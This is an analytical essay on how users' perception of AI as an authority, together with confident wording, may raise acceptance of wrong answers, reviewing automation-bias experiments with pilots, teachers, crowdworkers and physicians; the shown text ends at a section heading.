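# Perceived authority and the harm done by confident AI errors

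## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A source has perceived authority when a user believes it is more competent or wiser than they are on the matter at hand, whether or not it is. Patients see doctors this way, drivers see satellite navigation this way, and many people now see AI models this way. Perceived authority matters for safety because language models, the systems behind chatbots, give wrong answers as fluently and confidently as right ones, and a wrong answer does damage only when somebody acts on it.

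Suppose two people who take the blood thinner warfarin ask a chatbot whether they can add ibuprofen for a sore back. Both get the same short reply saying the combination is safe, when in fact it raises the risk of serious bleeding. One of them uses chatbots to work out what to ask a pharmacist, so they call the pharmacy and lose ten minutes. The other thinks the chatbot knows more medicine than any pharmacist and takes the tablets. They read the same error in the same tone and differed only in their opinion of the chatbot.

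Stories like this suggest that perceived authority may multiply the harm of overconfident errors. But that statement combines several claims, and some are much easier to support than others.

### Reliance, trust and calibration

Deference means putting a source's judgment in place of one's own because of the source's standing. Reliance is the observable act of adopting a model's answer or acting on it. The two often go together, but a programmer may paste in a model's code to save time while thinking poorly of the model. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat reliance as behaviour and trust as a state of mind, and they list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons besides trust that people rely on AI. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who look up health information with language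 models, cites experimental work in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor measure of how often people adopt a model's answers.

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, defines two rates for measuring this, how often a user accepts correct output and how often the user catches incorrect output. One minus the catch rate is the error acceptance rate, the share of a model's wrong answers that users adopt. A single figure for overall reliance can't show whether that reliance is appropriate, because someone who follows 80% of a model's answers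 might be rejecting exactly the bad ones or might be accepting four in five without looking. According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), researchers still confuse measuring reliance with measuring appropriate reliance.

Model calibration is how closely the confidence a model has or states matches how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it rates at 90% should be correct. User calibration is how closely users' confidence in a model's answers matches how often those answers are right. Users can be poorly calibrated even when the model is well calibrated, because the wording of an answer can leave out uncertainty that is present in the model's internal probabilities. Researchers have measured the calibration gap, which is the difference between users' confidence in the answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is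 the difference between how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones and how well its users can.

### A formula and a worked example

A rough formula shows where authority comes in:

> expected harm = chance of error × chance that the user accepts the error × cost of acting on it

Developers can reduce the chance of error by making a model more accurate, and experimenters can set it by planting wrong answers, as researchers did in one trial with physicians. The harm from an error depends on the subject, since a wrong dose of warfarin can do more harm than a wrong release date for a film. Perceived authority and stated confidence (how sure the answer sounds) both affect the chance that a user relies on a wrong answer.

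In a hypothetical case, a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and each error that a user accepts causes one unit of harm. Users have either a low or a high opinion of the model, and they see either hedged or confident answers.

| | Hedged answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low perceived authority | acceptance 20%, harm 20 | acceptance 30%, harm 30 |
| High perceived authority | acceptance 40%, harm 40 | acceptance 60%, harm 60 |

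Authority doubles the harm whether the answers are hedged (20% to 40%) or confident (30% to 60%). Confidence raises it by half in either row. Together they triple it, and neither changes the other's multiplier. If the last cell were 80% instead of 60%, confidence would still raise the harm by half among users who think little of the model, but it would double the harm, from 40% to 80%, among those who think highly of it. Authority would then also make people more susceptible to a confident tone.

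The example separates three claims: authority raises acceptance of errors, confidence raises acceptance of errors, and each strengthens the other's effect. Statisticians call the third an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. An experiment can test the claim about authority by changing only the source label, which tells users who or what produced an answer, and the claim about confidence by changing only the wording. To show an interaction, an experimenter needs to test all four combinations of label and wording, usually with far more participants, because the interaction is a difference between two differences.

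Whether authority and confidence interact also depends on the scale used. With 60% in the last cell, the multipliers are constant, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. There is one when harm is counted in units, because confidence adds 10 units in the top row and 20 in the bottom. The usual regression for yes-or-no outcomes works in odds, and on that scale authority multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 2.7 for hedged answers and 3.5 for confident ones. A reported interaction, or the absence of one, therefore has to be read with the paper's scale in mind. For questions of harm, the number of people harmed is probably the more relevant scale, and on that scale two factors can compound each other even when neither changes the other's multiplier.

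Confidence and perceived authority are also hard to separate in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues list assertive phrasing, citations and a confident tone among the features of model output that can reinforce perceived authority. If they are right, an experimenter who makes the answers more confident also moves some users from the top row of the table to the bottom row, and part of the apparent effect of confidence is an effect of authority. The interaction could even be reversed, with perceived authority weakening the effect of confidence. A user who believes everything a source says would ignore its hedges, so a confident tone would add nothing for that user.

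*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that people defer to a chatbot mainly because they believe it has superior authority on the question. A human-like manner makes a chatbot seem like something one could defer to, but that isn't enough, since many humans aren't worth asking about a dosage or a contract. The paper cites an experiment in which a system displayed explanations that contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". The argument is conceptual and relies on other people's experiments, and it predicts a large effect of authority without measuring one.

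### Why deference is often rational

Most of what people know about viruses, tax law or jet engines comes from what other people tell them, and a person who refused to believe any of it would be worse informed. Philosophers call a source whose word deserves special weight an epistemic authority. The handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) distinguishes sources that a person merely believes to be far better placed to know from sources that really are. If the definition requires only the belief, a person's authority can know less than that person does. An authority must also be substantially better placed, so someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

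The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* gives the most demanding answer to how much weight an authority's word should get. In a passage quoted in Baril's review of the book, Zagzebski writes that the authority's believing something is "a reason for me to believe p that replaces my other reasons". The person still has those other reasons but stops weighing them, much as a driver stops at a red light without weighing the law against being late for work. The person is justified in doing this if they carefully judge for themselves that believing the authority will serve them better than working the matter out alone. Zagzebski also counts instruments such as thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

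Zagzebski's main argument for the view is about track records and comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do on some kind of question. I could form my own opinion first and then add some extra weight to the authority's side. My error rate would fall to the authority's in the cases where the extra weight changed my mind, but it would stay at my own higher rate in the rest. So every compromise does worse than always following the authority. Zagzebski also cites an experiment with lights. If a green light flashes 75% of the time, people tend to guess green on 75% of the trials, which makes them right 62.5% of the time. Rats pick green every time and are right 75% of the time.

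Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, defends the rival view that an expert is an advisor whose word is one more piece of evidence, though perhaps very strong evidence. She asks how anyone who has set aside their other reasons could notice that an authority has said something absurd. Zagzebski replies that when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient trusts the belief that this is too many more than the belief that the doctor is a good guide, so the doctor ceases to be an authority. Lackey objects that the patient is then still weighing the doctor's word against other evidence, and her objection is hard to dispute. She adds that the track-record argument shows at most that one should follow the authority, which one could do by treating its word as overwhelming evidence without setting aside everything else. There are also better policies than always following the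 authority, such as following it except when its answer is highly doubtful.

Much depends on a condition that Raz states in passing, that no other relevant information is available. Jäger retells a story from the logician Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot planned a long flight and calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor told him that 5,500 would do and that he should take a different route, then walked off to his plane without giving reasons. Bocheński followed him, perhaps wisely. Jäger takes the story as some evidence, but not proof, that the instructor was unaware of the trainee's reasons. If the trainee had known something about that day's flight that the instructor did not, he would have had a reason to speak up. Zagzebski's advice and Lackey's are much the same when the person asking has no information at all, but they differ when the person has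 some.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) extends the dispute to AI. Lange accepts that some AI systems have earned the status of authorities in narrow fields, but he argues that the case against total replacement is stronger for them than for people, partly because they show no hesitation or self-doubt that might alert a user. This is one reason to expect authority and confidence to compound, since a uniformly confident tone removes the warning that a hedge would give. Lange says the user should defer by default but hold back when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when the user has reasons the system probably did not take into account. These tests seem sensible but rather hard to apply. The first two require knowledge about the system that few people have, and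 a general-purpose chatbot hardly has a validated domain. None of the four would lead the person who takes warfarin and does not know that it interacts with ibuprofen to hold back, unless a leaflet or a pharmacist happened to disagree with the chatbot.

### Comparing the user with and without the model

If deference can be rational, a full account of harm must include people who reject a correct answer and then get the matter wrong, as well as people who accept errors. The table above omits the people who reject correct answers.

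Suppose the two extreme users from the example also see 900 right answers. The sceptic accepts 20% of the 100 wrong answers and half of the right ones. The deferential user accepts 60% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. When they reject an answer, they rely on their own judgment, so the number of questions each finally gets wrong depends on how good that judgment is. The figures assume that a user's own mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

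| Final errors in 1,000 questions | User right 50% of the time alone | User right 95% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 500 | 50 |
| Sceptical user | 285 | about 47 |
| Deferential user | 125 | about 67 |
| User who accepts everything | 100 | 100 |

The weak user does better with each step towards deference and best by accepting everything, as Raz's argument implies. The deferential strong user, however, does worse than a strong user with no model. In both columns, the deferential user accepts three times as many of the model's errors as the sceptic, so the error acceptance rate alone cannot be used to determine whether authority did harm on balance. The result can also change depending on how serious each outcome is, since one accepted error about a drug may outweigh a hundred missed chances to learn something useful.

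Readers of published results can easily overlook what is being compared. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. As summarised there, the experiment compared two ways of using advice and does not show how either group would have done with no advice.

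### Automation bias in the simulated cockpit

Psychologists were studying this problem long before chatbots, under the name automation bias. It is the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice, or to take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, instead of checking the evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) stress in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias can persist even when people have contradictory information in front of them. Researchers most often trace it to an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same study in more detail.

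Eighty undergraduates each worked alone at a computer that simulated some of the tasks of flying an airliner. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. There were 100 events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no prompt for six, and gave a wrong instruction on six. The experimenters had warned the students who used the aid that it could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students could have caught every mistake by glancing at the rest of the screen.

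When the aid gave no prompt, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events (41%), while students without one missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students obeyed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (about 65%), even though the correct reading was on their screen. Only one student obeyed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

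Skitka and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the 1999 paper that students without automation out-performed those who had it. The figures in the NASA report support this only for the events on which the aid failed. Over the whole session, the aided group got 88.67 events right and the unaided group 83.68. Aided students got about 11 more events right among the 88 that the aid handled well, and about six fewer among the other twelve. On six of those twelve, the aid gave wrong instructions, which the unaided students never received and so could not follow. A simulated aircraft with the aid was safer on average but more dangerous when the aid failed, and which of these matters more depends on what the twelve events were.

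Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists deference to authority as one of four possible explanations for the students' errors, because people tend to conform to authority figures and may think the computer is smarter than they are. The other three are mental shortcuts, the reduced effort that psychologists see in groups, and a feeling that responsibility had passed to the machine. The data fit this last explanation at least as well as deference to authority. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of monitoring made more errors of both kinds. The students also underrated the aid, estimating on average that its instructions were correct 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Evidently, people can underrate a machine and still follow its instructions.

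Professional pilots did no better. In simulated flights, nearly all shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire that they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a warning was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire, so a survey of their attitudes would not have revealed their reliance on it.

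### What to ask of each case

Investigators can vary authority, measure it, or assume it. An experimenter varies it by giving different people the same answer under randomly assigned source labels, and can then attribute a difference in acceptance to the label. Investigators can measure it by asking users how highly they regard a system, but people who regard it highly may also know less about the subject or be in more of a hurry. Other investigators see only that people followed a system and assume that they did so because they looked up to it. The flight study by Skitka and colleagues belongs in this last group, because it varied whether there was an aid at all, and authority was one guess about why the aid's presence mattered.

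The cockpit experiment did not vary confidence: the aid gave its right and wrong instructions in the same way. It therefore cannot show whether fewer participants would have followed a hedged instruction. Studies in which every answer sounds sure cannot separate the effects of tone and content, and they cannot show an interaction.

The result also depends on the comparison, which might be the same person with no model, the same answer from a human, a more cautious wording, or nothing at all. The flight study has a strong comparison for missed events, because the unaided students faced the same ones. It has none for the wrong instructions. Two in three obeyed them, but the study doesn't show how many would have obeyed a human co-pilot who made the same mistake.

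## Wrong grades labelled as AI and wrong medical answers with no label

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 working Greek schoolteachers and asked each to review one piece of student work. Some thought a wrong grade came from an AI and others thought the same grade came from a colleague, which gives the experiment the human comparison that the cockpit study lacked. An answer can also gain authority from the way it reads, and MIT researchers examined this by showing people medical answers without saying who wrote them.

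### The same grade from a colleague or an AI

Each teacher saw an exercise in their own subject with five parts, a list showing which parts were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four parts were correct, so the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one part was correct, so it deserved a 2. The researchers randomly varied which version each teacher saw and whether the 5 was attributed to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. They could work out the fair grade by counting the correct parts.

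Goulas and colleagues' outcome measure is the grading fairness gap, the absolute difference between the teacher's grade and the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully would have a gap of 0.

| Average gap, in points | "Colleague" label | "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
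| Grade too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, the gap was 22% wider under the AI label than in the colleague group, a difference of 0.30 after a regression adjusted for county, subject, age and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. Random assignment should make such adjustments small, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

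Only the label differed between the groups, so the experiment can test authority. If the researchers had compared real AI grades with real colleagues' grades, the AI might have made subtler mistakes, and teachers might have missed them for that reason alone. But the experiment tests only relative authority. A colleague also has some authority, and a teacher may hesitate out of tact to overrule one. Equal gaps in the two groups could mean that teachers deferred heavily to both sources or hardly at all to either.

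Teachers left much of the error in place under both labels. Those who thought a colleague had given the harsh 5 ended up 1.38 points from the fair grade on average, and the AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Goulas and colleagues say the teachers anchored strongly on the suggested grade. But no group graded the work without a suggestion, so some of the gap may come from ordinary marking habits, such as giving a weak student credit for effort. That would help explain why the gaps were wider in the lenient version.

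### Why the direction of the error matters

Both errors were three points wide and equally easy to see. The teachers' response seems to have depended on both the source and the grade, since an AI label that simply multiplied the acceptance of errors would have widened both gaps. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the three economists, offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026): "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." She adds that people don't give a lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt.

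A defender of the multiplier could reasonably answer that strictness raised the AI's standing. But an AI's authority would then depend on what it had just said, not only on whether people see it as an AI. People might defer more to a warning that a drug is dangerous than to a reassurance that it is safe, although nobody in this experiment judged claims of that kind.

The asymmetry is probably real, but it is less certain than the headline suggests and needs replication. The confidence interval for the lenient version runs up to 0.41, so it includes the 0.30 found in the harsh version. Goulas and colleagues fitted one model to all the teachers and report that the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions. But if we treat the two published estimates as independent, they differ by about 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.28, which would not be statistically significant.

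After entering their grade, the teachers rated the grader's ability, responsibility and other qualities. They rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, though by less in the harsh one. This is a problem for Goulas and colleagues' conclusion that teachers credited the AI with more competence and so let its strict grade stand. They based that conclusion on a mediation analysis of the ratings, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured belief. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. (The estimates overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%.)

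These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, then ability could explain a wider gap only if teachers who thought less of the grader corrected less, which would be the opposite of deference. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so the ratings may partly be attempts to justify it. The experiment is good evidence that an AI label can lead teachers to accept more of a harsh error, but the reason may not be that they saw the AI as an authority.

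### Who deferred, and what they thought of AI

The label's effect in the harsh version was largest among humanities teachers, at 0.53 points. It was 0.49 among teachers who said they were good with technology, 0.46 among those under 51 and 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate. Among older teachers, science and mathematics teachers, and those with less education or less confidence with technology, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Megalokonomou calls this pattern "counterintuitive and concerning", because the people who push for AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The paper is more cautious because the confidence intervals of some of these groups overlap. A significant effect among younger teachers and an insignificant one among older teachers do not, on their own, show that the groups differ.

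As a group, the teachers did not think highly of AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged 0.03 on whether AI can grade fairly, −1.03 on willingness to let it grade, and −1.33 on whether this would be ethical. They were more willing to use AI to prepare lessons, which 48% did at least weekly, though 26% had never tried it. Three in four of the written reservations about AI grading concerned moral matters, especially a student's circumstances. One teacher asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. Another thought AI was fair and accurate in science subjects but no good at grading the humanities, where the AI label had its largest effect. Like the pilots who followed the false fire warning, these teachers would probably have said in a survey that they would not defer.

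The task was also much simpler than ordinary marking. Teachers had a list of right and wrong parts, and the suggested grade came with no explanation or statement of confidence. Goulas and colleagues think a tired teacher marking an ambiguous essay might rely more on the AI or more on their own reading.

### Medical answers with no source

Readers in the MIT study saw medical answers with no label. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, an online platform where physicians reply. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI's answers as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate. *NEJM AI* published the paper, originally titled *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

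The study had 300 participants in three experiments of 100 each. In the first, participants guessed whether a physician or an AI had written an answer and were right about half the time, about what chance would give. They rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

In the second experiment, 96 people passed the screening, and each rated ten answers without knowing the source. The answers were drawn at random from a pool of 90, which had 30 of each kind.

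| Average rating | Physicians' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the accurate AI answers significantly more valid, trustworthy and complete than the physicians' answers, and the less accurate AI answers about the same as the physicians'. Their stated willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly among the three kinds of answer. According to the abstract, inaccurate answers would also lead people to seek unnecessary medical care, but participants were not significantly more inclined to seek care after these answers than after a physician's. A patient who did see a doctor might also find out that the chatbot was wrong.

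Since participants did not know who had written an answer, any difference in trust between the three kinds of answer had to come from the text. But Shekar and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they had put the question to their own doctor, which may have given every answer some of a doctor's authority. A rating of 4.06 for a poor answer therefore doesn't show how much authority the text would have had on its own.

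It is unclear which features of the text earned the trust. The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in emotional tone, reading ease or length, which can raise readers' confidence by itself. Participants did say they understood the AI's answers better (averages of about 4.5 for the AI and 3.97 for the physicians), and the published examples suggest why. When a football player asked how to tape his hands, the physician's reply had several misspellings and an unclosed bracket, but it explained that badly rolled tape can cut off circulation. GPT-3 replied in tidy sentences and left this warning out. The comparison is rather unfair to the physicians, because doctors usually post on such forums as volunteers and may not have been giving their best answers, as PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out.

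The fairer comparison is between the AI's accurate and less accurate answers, which came from the same model and had much the same style. Participants judged 95% of the accurate answers valid and 87% of the less accurate ones, so they were only slightly able to tell them apart.

But 87% is not an error acceptance rate, because some of the less accurate answers may have been incomplete or doubtful rather than plainly wrong. The four physicians could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a reply was accurate, and an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" fell into the less accurate group. The physicians also knew that they were judging an AI, which seems to have affected their ratings. When three of them also rated answers written by physicians, they scored the AI's answers as significantly less accurate, but six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference.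 With so few raters, this contrast may reflect differences between the individual raters more than the effect of the label. Blind raters might still have put fewer answers in the less accurate group.

The study also did not measure how confident the answers sounded. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The physician said no and explained that the usual treatment is to drain the air from around the collapsed lung. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but "this is not guaranteed". That reply is misleading but hedged, so a confident tone does not fully explain why participants trusted poor answers.

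In the third experiment, the researchers told each of 100 new participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance, regardless of their real source. These labels had little effect overall. People trusted the accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the doctor label did not significantly raise their trust in the less accurate ones. If that pattern were real, a doctor's authority would increase the benefit of right answers without increasing the harm from wrong ones. But only about 33 people saw each label, and the researchers tested many ratings, so one or two significant results could easily have occurred by chance.

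### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known experiments on whether people prefer advice from machines or from people have conflicting results. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical algorithm's forecasts or to a human's. People who had watched the algorithm at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They also found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after the same mistake. This finding implies that a teacher who sees an AI's wrong grade next to a list that proves it wrong should be especially ready to correct it, but the Greek teachers did the opposite when the grade was harsh.

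*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that lay people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm. Participants estimated quantities in a picture and predicted which songs would become popular and who would be attracted to whom. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

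The two findings are compatible if people trust an algorithm more than a person at first but then lose that trust faster. They lose it only if they notice a mistake. A forecaster soon learns whether a prediction came true, but someone who asks a chatbot about warfarin and ibuprofen may never connect a later bleed with the answer. Aversion to algorithms would offer little protection against such errors.

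Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, found that the preference also depends on the task. They gave crowdworkers identical advice under an AI label or a human label and told everyone that it was 80% accurate. Participants gave an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice, and could then move the slider. With the AI label, they moved the slider about six percentage points more often when judging the period of a painting, the city in a photograph or a person's income, but about six points less often when judging whether an online comment was sarcastic. This matched their beliefs, since most thought an AI would be better at the first three tasks and a person better at spotting sarcasm.

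Among people who changed their answers, the label made no significant difference to the size of the change. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore describe advice-taking as two decisions, whether to use the advice and how much weight to give it. In their account, the source affects only the first. The average gap in the Greek experiment combines the two decisions. It could have widened because more teachers left the 5 unchanged or because those who corrected it did so by less.

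Deferring more also helped these participants on average, because the advice was right more often than they were. On the painting task, their accuracy rose by 11.8 points with AI-labelled advice and by 7.1 points with human-labelled advice.

One of their follow-up experiments bears on whether authority and confidence strengthen each other. On the painting task, the researchers told separate groups that the same advice was 65%, 80% or 95% accurate. The advice appeared as a point on a scale, and points nearer the end of the scale were more confident. When the advice was one standard deviation more confident, the odds that people would move rose by about 22% among those who believed it was 65% accurate, about 17% among those who believed it was 80% accurate, and 9% among those who believed it was 95% accurate. The first two increases were statistically significant, but the third was not.

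This looks like the reversed interaction, in which people who already think highly of a source pay less attention to how sure it sounds. The evidence is thin because it comes from one task and the researchers report no test of whether the three figures differ. Still, it does not support the idea that authority makes people more susceptible to confidence.

### Labels among experts and in recent studies

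Experts seem to respond less to labels than crowdworkers do. When Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists whether to biopsy a skin lesion, the dermatologists changed their answers in just under 30% of cases under either label. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, with wrong advice in two of the eight cases. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI. But the label did not significantly affect either group's diagnostic accuracy, and there was no sign that the AI label made wrong advice especially persuasive. About 42% of the non-radiologists and 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice.

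This may not contradict the Greek result. Gaube and colleagues compared an AI with an experienced radiologist, whereas the Greek study compared an AI with someone of the teachers' own rank. People might defer to an AI more than to a peer, but only as much as to a senior specialist. However, rank alone would not explain the result of a follow-up that used the same materials but only correct advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) found that physicians diagnosed more accurately when they thought the advice came from an AI.

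Jackson Lu and his co-authors, in a 2025 paper described in MIT's *How we really judge AI*, propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and think the task does not call for attention to the individual. MIT Sloan reports that they tested this on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and found the pattern they expected. The theory fits the Greek teachers' complaints that AI graders have no information about a student's circumstances. It doesn't obviously explain why the label mattered for harsh grades and not for lenient ones, since the task was the same in both. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied with the subject and with the words researchers used for the AI, and they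 suspect that much of it comes from how researchers study the question.

Studies from 2026 still find modest effects. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* is unusual among them because it tests an obvious mistake. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice nearly half a standard deviation higher with an "Expert" label than with no label. The label made comparatively little difference to advice in an expert's style. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses the data from Vodrahalli and colleagues and finds that people revised their beliefs similarly under human and AI labels.

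Favourable ratings need not change what people do, either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people judged chatbot advisers more rational and trustworthy than human ones, but gave no more to charity after talking to a chatbot than after talking to a person or getting no advice.

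## Physicians given deliberately wrong diagnostic advice

Participants in the MIT study only rated medical answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI*, reports a trial in which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave physicians flawed advice and scored the diagnoses they then made. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Because the researchers planted the errors and assigned them at random, there is little doubt that the errors lowered the physicians' scores, but it is much less clear whether it mattered that the advice came from an AI.

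### Six cases and three planted errors

The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, alongside their usual reference sources. The 22 physicians in the control group had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The Lahore University of Management Sciences sponsored the trial. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and of a kind that trained doctors should be able to identify.

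For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the diagnosis they thought most likely, and up to three next steps. Three graders marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The most accurate top diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative earned 9, and every other item earned at most 1.

| Average score | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
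|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning (main outcome) | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis alone | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The two rows are largely the same result, because the top diagnosis makes up 60% of the 30-point maximum if a physician gives one finding for and one against each diagnosis. LUMS's *Trust or Verify* (2025), an earlier registration of the trial, gave the top diagnosis only 2 points, which would be less than a tenth of the total. Those weights would probably have shrunk the effect without removing it. If the maximum was 30 points, the published differences imply a gap of about 7 or 8 percentage points on everything except the top diagnosis, and roughly 8 or 9 overall under the earlier weights.

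The spread of the top-diagnosis scores shows that very few answers got half marks, so the averages can be read as shares of correct diagnoses. The control group, whose advice was error-free, got the top diagnosis wrong in about one case in ten. Physicians given flawed advice got it wrong in about one in four, but that figure includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If they did as well on those three as the control group did, they got about two in five of the cases with flawed advice wrong. On the same assumption, the 14-point difference in the main score becomes about 28 points for the cases with flawed advice.

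Only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to the summary in NEJM Clinician. If the errors harmed only those who did, their scores on the flawed cases fell by around 40 points. All these estimates are imprecise, because each group had only 22 physicians and the adjustment moved the main result from 11.6 points to 14.0.

The trial's estimates of automation bias could also be too high. A physician who spots an error in the second case may distrust good advice in the fourth and lose marks by relying on it too little. That loss would count as automation bias in the trial's averages.

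### Harm from errors and the loss of good advice

The control group received good AI advice on all six cases, while the other group received it on only three. The difference between the groups' results therefore reflects both the harm from false advice and the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. The trial had no group without AI advice, which would have allowed these two effects to be separated.

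An earlier trial in Pakistan gives some idea of how large the second part could be. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training worked through up to six cases in 75 minutes. Those who could use a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If losing good advice lowers scores by 27.5 points per case, losing it in three cases out of six would lower the average by nearly 14 points, almost exactly the difference Qazi and colleagues found. On these figures, the physicians who received planted errors did about as well as they would have if the AI had given no answer in those three cases.

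The match may be a coincidence. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% in the later trial, well above the 71.4% that model users scored in the earlier one, so the cases or the marking probably differed. Good advice also does not always help this much. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that physicians with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than physicians without it, although the model alone scored higher. For physicians like these, losing good advice would explain very little of a 14-point gap, so most of the gap would have to be harm from the errors.

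The missing group matters for policy as well as theory. A hospital deciding whether to introduce such a tool needs to know how its doctors would do without it. The tool's errors will also usually affect fewer than half of all cases.

### Would the same errors from a person do less harm?

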